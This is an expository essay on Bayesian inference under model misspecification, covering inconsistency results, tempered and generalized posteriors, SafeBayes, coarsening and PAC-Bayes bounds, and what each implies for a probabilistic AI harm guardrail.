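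## Can Bayesian inference do worse than the best theory it has?

Yes. If the true theory is missing, the posterior can keep most of its weight on theories that predict worse than another theory in the same class, even if the better theory started with a large prior weight. Statisticians call this inconsistency under misspecification. If the class is finite, the data are independent and one theory is closest to the truth, the posterior eventually shifts to that theory because it predicts best on average, but this can take a long time. With an infinite class, the posterior may never recover.

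### A regression with points that are too easy

The best-known demonstration is an experiment by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, in the 2017 version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. The task is to predict a number Y from up to 50 variables. Each theory models Y as a weighted sum of the first few variables plus normally distributed noise. The theories differ in how many variables they use, in the weights and in the variance of the noise, but they all assume that this variance is the same for every data point.

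In the control runs, this assumption is true. Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise with a variance of 1/40. In the contaminated runs, a fair coin decides whether each data point is easy or noisy. At the easy points, Y and all the variables are exactly 0, with no noise. The noisy points follow the same formula as the control runs but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average variance is still 1/40.

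No theory in the class describes the contaminated data exactly, but one comes close. It uses the right four variables with the right coefficients, and its noise variance of 1/40 equals its expected squared error. Of all the theories in the class, it has the smallest expected squared error and the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs. Standard Bayesian inference did very well in the control runs. In the contaminated runs it favoured theories with many irrelevant variables, predicted badly and was overconfident about its accuracy. According to the paper's supplementary material, its squared error over the first 100 or so observations averaged about three times that of the best theory. The best theory's expected squared error is 0.025, so the error of Bayesian inference was roughly 0.075. Ignoring the data and always predicting zero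 would have done better, with an error of 0.045.

Bayesian inference did eventually recover. When Grünwald and van Ommen raised the maximum number of variables from 50 to 100, recovery took much longer, though the same change made almost no difference in the control runs. They take this as a strong sign that Bayesian inference would never recover if the number of variables had no limit, but they do not prove it. If a designer widens the class in the hope of including the truth and the truth is still missing, the extra theories can delay the discovery of the best one.

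The failure is also hard to spot in the data because it comes from the easy points, which lie exactly on the correct line. Statisticians usually worry about outliers, which lie far from where the model expects them. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained standard Bayes only on the noisy points, in a simpler version of the task, it performed very well. When they added a little noise to the easy points, the problem persisted on a smaller scale. Most other priors did not help. One commonly recommended prior worked with 50% easy points but failed badly when the share rose slightly.

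### Why the evidence rewards bad theories

The result looks paradoxical because the earlier limit on a mixture's log loss holds even if the truth is missing from the class. A similar limit holds for the regression, where the prior is spread over a continuum. So the posterior-weighted average must predict almost as well as the best theory, at least in log loss.

The average of many bad theories can be a good forecast. For example, suppose a machine is idle at a random half of all checks and running at the other half. Its alarm never sounds when it is idle, and sounds half the time when it is running. One simple theory assigns the alarm a probability of 25% at every check. Each of the other theories contains a fixed, infinite list of guesses about whether the alarm will sound at each running check. It assigns 99% probability to the listed guess when the machine is running, and 99% to silence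 when the machine is idle. The simple theory has half the prior weight, and the other half is spread evenly over all possible lists.

| Forecast | Log loss when idle | Log loss when running | Average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple theory | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Any single list | 0.01 | 2.31 | 1.16 |
| Average over all lists | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Each list on its own predicts far worse than the simple theory. But when the machine is running, half of the lists predict one result and half predict the other, so their average is 50%, which is correct. Together, the lists gain about 0.21 nats per check on the simple theory, so after 100 checks the odds typically favour the lists by more than a billion to one. The posterior favours lists that match nearly all the past results, but their predictions for the next check when the machine is running are no better than chance. Since there is always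 another check to predict, the simple theory never recovers.

A forecast with a lower log loss can be turned into a shorter encoding of the data, so here the average compresses the data better than the best single theory could. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. It can happen only if some mixture of theories is closer to the truth than any single theory, which is when the mixture condition from the section on the missing true theory fails.

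The easy points in the regression are like the idle machine. All the variables are 0 there, so the coefficients have no effect. Theories with very different coefficients therefore agree at these points, and the average can predict Y = 0 with a very small variance. The best single theory must use a variance of 1/40 everywhere, which is too large for the easy points. In a simplified task from the paper's 2014 version, the average predicts worse than the best theory at the other points, but it loses less there than it gains at the easy ones.

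This also explains how log loss can be good while squared error is bad. If a single theory in this class has close to the best possible log loss, its squared error is also close to the best possible. This doesn't hold for an average of theories, which can achieve low log loss by making confident predictions at the easy points. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that someone who only wants low log loss has no reason to object to standard Bayes.

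The average's lead over the best theory also lowers that theory's posterior. By Bayes' rule, a total lead of K nats over any theory makes its posterior e^−K times its prior. In a contaminated run that Grünwald and van Ommen plotted, the lead exceeded 30 nats after about 90 observations, so the posterior density at the best theory was less than a ten-trillionth of its prior density. If the data came from a theory drawn from the prior, the chance of so large a lead over that theory would be at most e^−30.

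A plausible set offers some protection against this because it ranks theories one at a time. In the alarm example, each individual list has zero weight, so the simple theory would stay in the set even though it has almost no influence on the posterior average. The protection fails if individual bad theories can rank above the best one.

### A proof that the failure can last forever

In 2004, Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that Bayesian inference can do worse than the best theory it has. Their system learns to sort examples into two categories. For a guardrail, these could be harmful and harmless actions, in equal numbers.

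Every example has an infinite list of yes-or-no features, and each classifier reports one of them. The good classifier is wrong at random on, say, 20% of examples. Each of the others is wrong on 30%. They are always right on the 40% of examples that are easy, and on the 60% that are hard, each has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others.

To apply Bayes' rule, the system turns each classifier into a theory by assuming it has the same error rate on every example. This common method causes the misspecification, because no theory can express the difference between easy and hard examples.

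Suppose the system has seen 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard. Any given bad classifier has a 2^−600 chance of guessing all 600 correctly, but there are infinitely many classifiers, and one of roughly the first 2^600 will have a perfect record by luck. If the prior weight of the k-th classifier falls only slightly faster than 1/k, the lucky one has a prior weight of roughly 2^−600. It has made no mistakes, so its likelihood adds no further penalty. Even if the good classifier has half of the prior weight, its roughly 200 mistakes reduce its likelihood to about 2^−722, so the odds in favour of the lucky classifier are about 2^122, or more than 10^36, to 1.

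More data make this worse. The classifier the system currently relies on soon makes mistakes on new hard examples, but by then another classifier has made no mistakes so far, and the system switches to it. The system therefore always relies on a classifier that has been right so far but will be wrong 30% of the time from now on. Grünwald and Langford prove that predicting with the whole posterior can do just as badly.

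In general, if the best classifier has an error rate of μ, their construction can trap Bayes at any error rate below H(μ)/2, where

H(μ) = −μ · log₂ μ − (1 − μ) · log₂(1 − μ).

The gap is largest when the best error rate, μ, is 20%, where Bayes can get stuck at an error rate just under 36.1%. When μ is 5%, it can get stuck at just over 14%. The long-run share of mistakes can't exceed H(μ), which is about 29% when μ is 5%.

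If the prior weights fall like 1/k², or with any higher power of k, the possible gap shrinks, although some gap remains when μ is small enough. Priors based on code length can have slowly falling weights. One of Grünwald and Langford's examples is Jorma Rissanen's standard prior for the whole numbers.

This counterexample works for any prior weight below 1 on the best theory, unlike those of Freedman and of Diaconis and Freedman, which depend on that weight being small. So when the class of theories is infinite, Bengio and colleagues' suggestion to substitute the closest theory for a missing true one needs further conditions.

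If a guardrail with α = 0.0001 were used here, its plausible set would contain hundreds of lucky classifiers. On a hard example they would disagree, and at least one would almost certainly classify the action as harmful. The guardrail would then block every harmful action, along with about 60% of the harmless ones. Taking the most pessimistic estimate is much safer here than taking the average, because the classifiers guess independently.

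But the good theory has dropped out of the plausible set, along with any prediction that only it makes. Suppose it also gives a high probability of harm for some action nobody has tried, while the lucky theories all give a low one. Its warning is then lost because the lucky theories fit other observations better, even though the data contain no evidence about that action.

### Brittleness

The failures so far concern a fixed class of theories. The posterior might also depend on details of the theories that nobody could hope to get right. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) summarizes theorems showing that, under certain conditions, arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the class can change a posterior estimate by an arbitrarily large amount. The theorems apply to continuous quantities, and to fine-grained approximations of them, when the modeller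 has only finite information about the process that generates the data. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) considers a modeller who specifies a large but finite number of averages, called moments, and leaves everything else open.

An example shows how a tiny change can have such a large effect. Suppose a sensor gives a reading between 0 and 1 to six decimal places. Two theories have equal prior weight, and both make all million readings equally likely, but under one, an action is harmful, and under the other, it is safe. The sensor reads 0.271828, and the posterior stays at 50% for each theory.

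If we change the first theory to give this reading zero probability and share the difference among the other readings, no event's probability changes by more than one in a million. But the reading now rules out the first theory, which predicts harm. Making the same change to the second theory instead would make the prediction of harm certain. If the reading had more decimal places, an even smaller change would be enough.

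Owhadi and colleagues report that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. For a coin, changing a probability from 0.5 to 0.499999 barely changes the posterior. They also suggest that learning and robustness conflict. This fits the example, since a system can learn from a precise reading only if its theories may give that reading different probabilities.

One reply is that the altered theory is close to the original only by a lenient measure. The largest change in the probability of any event is tiny, but the ratio between the old and new probabilities of the observed reading is infinite. If no probability could change by more than a factor of 1.000001, altering the theories would change the odds between any two of them by at most a factor of about 1.000002 per reading, or 1.002 over 1,000 readings. A small KL divergence does not limit the change in this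 way. If the altered theory gave the reading a probability of 10^−15 instead of zero, its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.00002 nats, but the alteration would still change the odds after that reading by a factor of a billion.

The alteration also had to target the reading that actually appeared. A modeller who made the same mistake at an arbitrary reading before the measurement would have had a one-in-a-million chance of being affected. The theorems therefore describe a worst case and don't show that ordinary modelling errors have such large effects.

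Milder versions occur in practice. Jewson notes that slightly changing a model's tails, or removing one outlier, can lead to very different conclusions. In the earlier faulty sensor example, the 1% of readings at 100 pull the mean of the closest normal distribution up to 1. Giving each theory an additional 1% chance of a reading from anywhere in a wide range changes its probabilities by at most one percentage point, but moves the mean of the closest theory from 1 to about 0.

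### How common is the failure?

Several conditions rule out permanent failure when the data are independent. For classifiers, a finite VC dimension is enough, because it limits how many ways the members of the class can label a set of examples. Lucky perfect records then become impossible once there is enough data. More generally, Grünwald and van Ommen's supplementary material cites a theorem by Pierpaolo De Blasi and Stephen Walker. Under this theorem, the posterior eventually concentrates on the closest theory if, for any distance, however small, some finite set of theories includes one within that distance of every theory in the class. The supplement uses the theorem to explain why Bayes recovers when the number of variables is limited, and shows that the condition fails when the number is unlimited.

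Hypercompression is also impossible when the class is convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members. However, Grünwald and Langford warn that making the class convex may not help with the original classification task, because the mixture closest to the truth in KL divergence can classify worse than the best classifier in the original class.

The broad classes in proposals like the Scientist AI may or may not contain the mixtures of their members. A class of all programs contains the finite mixtures, at least when the weights are computable, because one program can average the forecasts of others. If the class limits program length, it may leave some mixtures out, because the program for a mixture can be longer than the limit. Data from an AI system's work may well resemble the contaminated regression, with many routine cases where nothing can go wrong and fewer difficult ones.

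There is limited evidence from real data. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a 2016 thesis by Rianne de Heide, who found the same overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution measurements from London. In both datasets the amount of noise appears to vary, as in the contaminated runs. Standard Bayes predicted substantially worse than SafeBayes, Grünwald's method for giving the data less influence on the posterior.

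More recent work has mostly addressed other consequences of misspecification. Jewson's 2026 review treats convergence to the closest theory as the normal result under regularity conditions, but doesn't estimate how often those conditions fail. It lists a 2020 follow-up by de Heide and colleagues among the methods for improving prediction with linear models, but most of the newer methods it covers are meant to correct the width of credible intervals or reduce the influence of outliers. According to the review, misspecification can't be ruled out even in some very complex models.

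## Do tempered and generalized posteriors repair the bound?

Tempered and generalized posteriors repair part of the bound, but neither adds a theory that the class lacks. A tempered posterior can keep the closest theory in the plausible set when the ordinary posterior would drop it. A generalized posterior, which replaces the likelihood with a chosen loss function, can sometimes lead the system to a theory with the right harm estimate.

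A tempered posterior raises each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before combining it with the prior:

P_η(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ)^η / Σ P(τ′) · P(D | τ′)^η

A learning rate of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a learning rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Suppose two theories have equal prior weight and one has a log loss 0.01 nats higher per observation. After 1,000 observations the gap is 10 nats, so with a learning rate of 1 the worse theory has about 0.00005 of the better one's weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap is 1 nat and the worse theory has about 0.37 of the better one's weight.

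In the earlier example, where the dataset contains every record ten times, the right rate is obvious, because 0.1 corrects the error exactly. Usually nobody knows how much the model overstates the evidence, so choosing the rate is the main difficulty.

### The harm bound with a learning rate

If the true theory T is in the class, the guarantee for sequential data survives tempering at any rate up to 1. Let r(τ) be the likelihood of the data under τ divided by their likelihood under T. The ordinary posterior of T is P(T) / Σ P(τ) · r(τ), and the tempered posterior is P(T) / Σ P(τ) · r(τ)^η. By Jensen's inequality, for η between 0 and 1, the average of the powers r(τ)^η is at most the average of r(τ) raised to the power η. Therefore

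P_η(T | D) ≥ P(T)^(1−η) · P(T | D)^η.

The original proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ordinary posterior of T never falls below δ · P(T). The tempered posterior then never falls below δ^η · P(T), so T stays in the tempered plausible set if α is below that value. For δ = 0.05 and P(T) = 0.001, α must be below 0.00005 at rate η = 1, but below about 0.00074 at η = 0.1. The inequality holds for all rates up to 1 at once, so a designer can pick the rate after seeing the data, by any method, without losing the guarantee.

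The drawback of a lower rate is that false theories also stay longer. With α = 0.0001, a theory that loses 0.01 nats per observation to T drops out after about 920 observations at rate 1 and about 9,200 at rate 0.1. If that theory wrongly predicts harm from a useful action, the guardrail blocks the action for ten times as long at the lower rate.

### Protecting the closest theory

When the truth is missing, the question is whether tempering protects the closest theory c. As before, let q(z) be the real probability of an observation z. The inverse of c's tempered posterior does not rise in expectation if

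Σ q(z) · (τ(z) / c(z))^η ≤ 1 for every theory τ in the class.

This is the central condition from *Fast rates in statistical and online learning*, applied to log loss. At rate 1 it is the mixture condition from the section on the missing true theory. If it holds at one rate, it holds at every lower rate. When the condition holds, Ville's inequality applies as it did for T, so if α is below δ · P(c), the closest theory stays in the tempered plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

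Lower rates help because the sum equals 1 at η = 0, and its slope there is c's KL divergence minus τ's. If c is strictly closer to the truth than τ, that slope is negative, so the sum falls below 1 as η rises from zero, before it eventually turns upward. Some positive rate therefore always works in a finite class with a single closest theory and bounded likelihood ratios.

For the earlier example, in which two theories put a fair coin's chance of heads at 0.42 and 0.6, the highest such rate was about 0.11. Without tempering, the upper limit on the chance that the worse theory ever reaches 99% posterior probability is about 60%. Tempering at that rate lowers the limit to about 1%.

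The largest rate that satisfies the central condition also corrects the credible intervals in the earlier example of normal data with an assumed standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is σ, the condition holds for rates up to 1/σ². Using a rate of 1/σ² makes the intervals σ times wider, which raises their coverage from 49% to 95% when σ = 3. With heavy-tailed data, though, the condition can fail at every positive rate.

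*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) explains this protection in another way. It replaces each theory τ with an imaginary one that gives z the probability q(z) · (τ(z)/c(z))^η, where q is the true distribution. Under the central condition these probabilities add up to at most 1, and the replacement for c is exactly q. Because q and c cancel, tempered updating on the real theories gives the same posterior as ordinary Bayesian updating on the imaginary ones, which include the true distribution.

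But the guardrail still uses c's estimate of harm. In the example of the two safeguards that often fail together, c assigns joint failure a probability of 0.01% when the true probability is 0.5%, and protecting c doesn't change its estimate.

### Ties and near-ties

No fixed learning rate protects a theory that is tied with another. In the fair coin example, with one theory putting the probability of heads at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the sum in the central condition is ½ · 9^η + ½ · 9^(−η), which is above 1 for every positive η.

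Tempering delays overconfidence but does not prevent it. At rate 0.1 and α = 0.0001, heads or tails must lead by 42, instead of 5, to exclude the less favoured theory. The plausible set still contains both theories about a third of the time after 10,000 tosses, but only about 3% of the time after a million. In general, a rate of η delays this kind of overconfidence by a factor of about 1/η², because the lead grows only with the square root of the number of tosses.

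A more realistic problem is a near-tie, which requires a very low learning rate. If the theories in the earlier example assign probabilities of 0.401 and 0.6 instead of 0.42 and 0.6, the highest rate that satisfies the central condition drops from 0.11 to about 0.005. At that rate, the better theory needs around two million tosses to reach a posterior of 99%. A designer also can't calculate the right rate in advance, because it depends on the unknown truth.

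### How SafeBayes picks a rate

SafeBayes chooses the rate by testing how well individual theories predict. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* gives the procedure:

1. List some candidate rates, such as 1, ½, ¼ and so on down to a minimum.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones. Then record the average log loss on the new observation of a theory drawn at random from that posterior.
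3. Add up the losses for each rate and choose the rate with the smallest total. If several rates tie, take the largest.

The random draw in the second step is essential. A Bayesian would more naturally score the posterior-weighted average forecast, but because of hypercompression, doing so tends to select a rate near 1, which does not fix the problem.

In the earlier alarm example, the posterior at rate 1 puts more weight on the lists of guesses than on the simple theory. The lists' average forecast has a log loss of 0.35 nats per check, although a single list loses 1.16. At rate ¼, the simple theory gains about 0.07 nats per check on the lists, so after 100 checks it typically has about 1,000 times their weight. The loss is then 0.56 nats per check, whether the system uses the average forecast or a random draw from the posterior. Rate 1 therefore does better on the average forecast (0.35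 against 0.56), but SafeBayes selects rate ¼ because it scores a random draw (0.56 against 1.16).

In the regression experiments with points that are too easy, SafeBayes predicted far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong, and hardly worse when it was right. In one run with 100 data points, it chose a rate of about 0.4. Standard ways of choosing models, including cross-validation, also had serious problems with this data. However, one of the four versions of SafeBayes that Grünwald and van Ommen tested was not competitive.

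### Putting a cap on the evidence

A fixed rate slows down the accumulation of evidence but doesn't limit its total. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose a rate that falls as the data grow. They assume that some theory in the class generated ideal data, and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version. The system therefore conditions on the ideal data being close to the observed data, as measured by KL divergence, without requiring an exact match. How close is uncertain, and they give the distance an exponential prior with mean 1/M. The resulting "coarsened" posterior is approximately a tempered posterior with the rate

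η = 1 / (1 + n/M)

after n observations. With little data the rate is close to 1. With a great deal of data, the total evidence approaches that of M observations and never exceeds it.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair. The experimenters want to tolerate corruption that shifts the share of heads by about two percentage points, which gives M = 1,250. If the observed share is 51%, the standard posterior eventually rejects fairness, but the coarsened posterior still supports it. If the observed share is 56%, the coarsened posterior rejects fairness too. Under the coarsened posterior, the best-fitting biased coin can gain at most about 0.25 nats on the fair coin in the first case and about 9 in the second.

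The cap also eventually resolves exact ties, but very slowly. For the theories 0.9 and 0.1 with M = 1,250, typical odds rise to about 7 × 10^16 to 1 at around 1,250 tosses. They fall back to 9 to 1 only after about M² tosses, or 1.6 million.

Miller and Dunson acknowledge that the main disadvantage of their method is that the posterior can remain too uncertain if the model turns out to be better than expected. This can hurt a guardrail when the truth is in the class but α is too large to guarantee that the plausible set includes it. The earlier true theory with a prior weight of 2^−100 needed about 420 tosses to enter the plausible set, so it would typically never enter with M below about 420.

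### Do the methods work in practice?

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing the rate. Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker choose it so that the tempered posterior gains as much information from the real data as the ordinary posterior would gain if the model were correct. Simon Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by reweighting or resampling the data. Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin target coverage directly. They resample the dataset many times and count how often the resulting 95% credible region contains the best estimate from the original data, lowering the rate if this happens less than 95% of the time and raising it if it happens more often.

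In the hardest regression task, the noise was 100 times larger at one end of a variable's range than at the other, but the model assumed constant noise. The second task was to estimate how much a patient's measured health must improve before the patient is likely to feel that a treatment worked. The model used a logistic curve, which had the wrong shape. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% regions in the most severe version of each task, with 400 observations.

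| Method | Average rate, regression | Coverage, regression | Coverage, treatment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage calibration (Syring and Martin) | 0.53 | 95% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 0.78 | 84% | 29% |
| Information matching (Holmes and Walker) | 0.89 | 81% | 23% |
| Bootstrap matching (Lyddon and colleagues) | 1.25 | 69% | 24% |

Only coverage calibration reached 95% coverage in the regression, and nobody has yet proved that it works in general. All four methods failed in the treatment task because the posterior was centred in the wrong place, and changing the learning rate mainly changes its spread. Their coverage was around 74% with 100 observations and lower with 400. Even coverage calibration only checks that the region contains the model's best fit. The methods performed much more similarly for milder errors and for several other kinds of wrong noise distribution.

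*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) proves results for smooth models with finitely many parameters, and lets the rate depend on the data in any way. If the rate falls toward zero more slowly than 1/n, the tempered posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting parameter. If it falls more slowly than 1/√n, the posterior mean is, for large samples, as good an estimate as the best-fitting parameter. The paper also shows that neither threshold can be relaxed.

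Both thresholds matter in practice. In a simulated regression with a missing variable, SafeBayes selected a roughly constant rate, but a standard form of Bayesian cross-validation selected rates that fell roughly like 1/n. Miller and Dunson's rate also falls like 1/n, which is why their posterior never concentrates on a single theory. These theorems show that the posterior will settle near the closest theory, but not whether that theory gives a guardrail the right probability of harm.

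An agent that chooses its own data raises a further difficulty. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) studies systems that search for the highest point of an unknown function by repeatedly choosing where to measure it. Such a system tends to measure near its best point so far and can become overconfident there. In a small example with two equally high peaks, a system with a rate of 0.1 had found the region around a peak by the tenth step, while those with rates of 0.5 and 1 were still stuck at lower values. Li and Luo also propose lowering the rate whenever prediction errors exceed the model's estimated uncertainty, and raising it again as predictions improve. They prove performance bounds for fixed rates, but not yet for this adaptive rule.

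Their bounds also show that extreme tempering doesn't always help. The benefit they found comes from exploration, since a less certain optimizer tries more places. A less certain guardrail with a worst-case rule instead blocks more actions.

### Cold posteriors in neural networks

In several experiments, neural networks have predicted better with rates above 1. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, trained networks to classify small images and to judge whether film reviews were positive. The ordinary Bayesian posterior predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way. Predictions improved when they raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to a power above 1. This is called the cold posterior effect because the power is the inverse of a quantity called temperature, so a higher power means a lower temperature.

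The best temperatures for the film reviews were between about 0.01 and 0.2, which is like counting each review 5 to 100 times. For the images, performance improved at temperatures below 0.1 and remained good even at 0.0001. Wenzel and colleagues checked their approximation of the posterior with several diagnostics and found it accurate. When they generated artificial data from the model, a temperature of 1 worked best, as Bayesian theory predicts.

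Later work traced much of the cold posterior effect to data preparation and the choice of prior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) identified data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, as the key factor and found no effect without it. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with augmentation, curation, or a poor prior, each on its own. Curated datasets keep examples whose labels people agree on, so each label is more reliable than the model assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect and that the exact conditions that produce it have been hard to identify.

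These results are compatible with the argument for low learning rates. In the normal example, the rate must be below 1 if the model underestimates the noise and above 1 if it overestimates it. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 and the model assumes 1, the rate that gives 95% coverage is 4.

For a harm bound, however, a rate above 1 (a temperature below 1) is risky even if it improves average predictions. Jensen's inequality then works in the other direction, so it no longer protects the posterior weight of the true theory, T. With equal prior weights, α = 0.0001 and a temperature of 0.1, T drops out as soon as a single rival's likelihood is about 2.5 times as high as T's, compared with about 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. A designer who tunes the temperature for accuracy could therefore disable the guarantee without noticing.

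### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

A generalized posterior replaces the negative log-likelihood with a loss function that the designer chooses:

posterior weight of τ ∝ prior weight of τ · exp(−w · total loss of τ on the data)

The number w sets the scale. With log loss and w = η, this is the tempered posterior.

Jewson explains how Bissiri, Holmes and Walker justified generalized posteriors in 2016. The ordinary posterior is the distribution over theories that minimizes the average log loss on the data plus the KL divergence from the prior. This description makes sense even if every theory is false. Replacing the log loss with another loss gives a different posterior, and updating on the data in two batches still gives the same result as updating on all of it at once.

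A general loss has no natural unit, unlike log loss, whose unit is fixed because probabilities add up to one. If a designer multiplies a general loss by 10, the best theory stays the same, but the posterior becomes as confident as if there were ten times as much data. So the designer must still choose the scale w, often using the same methods as for a learning rate.

In return, the designer can target the quantity of interest directly. In the treatment task, Wu and Martin replaced the logistic model with a loss that counts how often a given threshold misclassifies patients. With 400 observations and coverage calibration, the 95% intervals contained the true threshold 96% of the time, compared with 24% under the logistic model, but they were nearly three times as long. When SafeBayes set the scale instead, coverage was only 62%.

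A similar change can repair the harm bound in the safeguard example. Suppose the system scores each theory only on how well it predicts whether both safeguards fail, and ignores single failures. Every theory still treats the failures as independent, but one that gives each safeguard a failure rate of about 7% correctly puts the probability of joint failure at 0.5%. The posterior now concentrates on theories like this one, which are right about the harm even though they are badly wrong about each safeguard separately. For this one event, the class contains the truth, at least to within the spacing of its grid, so the original proof works almost unchanged.

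This repair needs records of the harm itself. If joint failures occur at a rate of one in 200 trials, a few thousand trials are enough. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the same loss would favor the theories that assign it the lowest probability.

### Robust losses and rare harms

Many generalized posteriors use losses that limit the influence of outliers. A common choice comes from the β-divergence, a family of distances that includes KL divergence as a limiting case. For a normal distribution with fixed variance, the loss on a reading x is −f(x)^β / β plus a constant, where f is the density under the theory and β > 0. Unlike log loss, this loss levels off as f(x) approaches zero. In the earlier faulty sensor example with β = ½, the readings at 100 have almost no effect, and the best mean is very close to 0 instead of 1.

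A bounded loss is useful if outliers are faults in the data. For a guardrail, though, unusual observations may be early signs of danger, and a bounded loss can make the system discount them for the same reason it discounts readings from a broken sensor.

The problem is easy to see with squared error on probabilities, another bounded loss. If a theory gives an event probability p and the true probability is q, its expected loss is (p − q)² higher than the true theory's. Estimating joint failure at 0.01% when the true probability is 0.5% therefore adds the same expected loss as estimating a common event at 50% when the true probability is 50.49%. Under log loss, the first error adds about 300 times as much as the second. So a robust loss may protect the system from bad records but make it slower to learn that a rare harm is fifty times more likely than it had estimated.

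### Scoring the average forecast

Changing the loss doesn't stop the posterior from shrinking around a single theory that predicts badly. In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) use ordinary Bayesian inference to fit a straight line to data that follow a sine wave. As the number of observations rises from 15 to 250, the posterior becomes more certain of a line that still misses the curve. They point out that generalized posteriors can contract in the same way.

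Their alternative, prediction-oriented inference, scores the average forecast of the whole posterior instead of scoring theories one at a time. The posterior can stay spread out when a mixture predicts better than any single theory. For the fair coin and the theories 0.9 and 0.1, the best choice is to give each theory half the weight, which makes their average forecast ½. Both theories stay in the plausible set no matter how many tosses follow. White and colleagues tested the approach on a polynomial model and on a simulation of a contaminant spreading underground and report that it can describe uncertainty better than standard inference.

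SafeBayes avoids relying on mixtures because their members may be bad theories, whereas prediction-oriented inference accepts bad members if their average is good. The choice between them depends on whether the system will use the average or the individual theories.

In the safeguard example, suppose a mixture gives 98% of the weight to a theory in which the safeguards never fail, and 2% to a theory in which each fails half the time, independently. The average forecast matches every true probability in the example, including the 0.5% for joint failure. In effect, the 2% stands for the power cuts that the individual theories leave out. Under the second theory alone, however, the probability of joint failure is 25%. A guardrail that uses the average would therefore get 0.5%, while one that takes the highest estimate in the plausible set would use 25%, fifty times the true probability, and block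 the action.

So mixtures can supply some missing theories, but only those that lie between the existing ones. If every theory in the class puts the probability of some harm below 1%, every mixture does too.

### What a guardrail gains from tempering

Tempering affects the plausible set much as lowering the threshold α does. If prior weights are equal, a theory has at least α times the leader's tempered weight exactly when it has at least α^(1/η) times the leader's ordinary weight, where η is the tempering rate. With α = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, the equivalent threshold on ordinary weights is about 10^−40. Tempering keeps the theories in the same order of likelihood but lets a theory fall further behind the leader before the guardrail excludes it.

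This helps for a while in the safeguard example with the original log loss. For α = 0.0001, the table compares the earlier limits on the plausible set's highest estimate of joint failure with the limits under two kinds of tempering. The capped column uses Miller and Dunson's rate with M = 57, which matches the cap to the closest theory's actual divergence from the truth, about 0.018 nats. A real designer would not know this divergence.

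| Trials | Rate 1 | Rate 0.1 | Evidence capped at 57 trials | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.55% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.018% | 0.05% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.012% | 0.018% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the bound becomes too low after about 1,100 trials instead of about 110. With the cap, the set can keep a sufficiently pessimistic theory forever.

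But no learning rate can make these theories account for how often the failures coincide, so the estimates would be the same if the true probability were only 0.01%. With the cap, a guardrail with a 0.1% limit could keep blocking the action in both cases, however much evidence of safety accumulated. A single theory that includes a shared cause of failure would let the system tell the two cases apart.

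Tempering also can't bring back a theory that the data have ruled out completely, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Changing the learning rate or the loss function doesn't help with a danger that arises only in situations missing from the data, such as the software update described earlier, unless some theory in the class already predicts that danger.

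## Which guarantees need no true theory at all?

PAC-Bayes bounds and regret bounds are called agnostic because they hold even if every theory in the class is false. A PAC-Bayes bound uses the rate of harm in a sample to limit the average rate in future cases. A regret bound limits how much worse a system predicts than the best theory in its class. A guardrail needs a limit on the probability that one particular action causes harm, which neither kind of bound provides.

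### Counting harms instead of explaining them

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct," meaning that a guarantee holds with high probability and up to a small error. "Bayes" refers to the prior that the bounds use.

A designer can apply such a bound to a guardrail by replacing the class of theories with a class of approval rules, each of which either approves or blocks a proposed action. A rule's loss is 1 if it approves an action that turns out to be harmful, and 0 otherwise. The designer has n independent cases from one unknown distribution and knows whether the action in each case was harmful. A rule's observed harm rate is its average loss on these cases, and its true harm rate is its expected loss on a new case from the same distribution.

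The designer gives the rules prior weights π before seeing the cases. Afterwards, the designer picks any distribution ρ over the rules, and the guardrail draws a rule from ρ for each new case. Let r be the average observed harm rate under ρ, and R the average true rate. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of ρ satisfies

kl(r‖R) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, credits this version to Andreas Maurer, who improved a bound by Matthias Seeger. The left side is the binary KL divergence between the two harm rates. The KL term on the right measures how far the designer has moved from the prior. If ρ puts all its weight on one rule with prior weight w, this term is ln(1/w).

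The bound holds for every ρ at once, so the designer can choose ρ after looking at the data. It can be an ordinary posterior, a tempered or loss-based one, or a distribution with no Bayesian interpretation.

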